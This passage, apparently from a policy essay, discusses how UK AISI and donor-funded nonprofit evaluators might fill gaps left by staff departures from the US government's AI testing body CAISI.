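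For now, another country's government may be a better substitute than philanthropy. UK AISI has more money and staff than CAISI, and the White House can't order it to stop publishing. According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. But UK AISI also has no direct regulatory powers, and it has to stay on good terms with American companies that could withdraw their cooperation.

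Donors can still fund jobs for the staff who have been leaving CAISI. A nonprofit evaluator could employ them, on work they are free to publish, until the government wants them back. These jobs should go to people who have already left or are about to. If a donor paid CAISI's remaining testers to leave, the government would lose the ability to test models, even in private.
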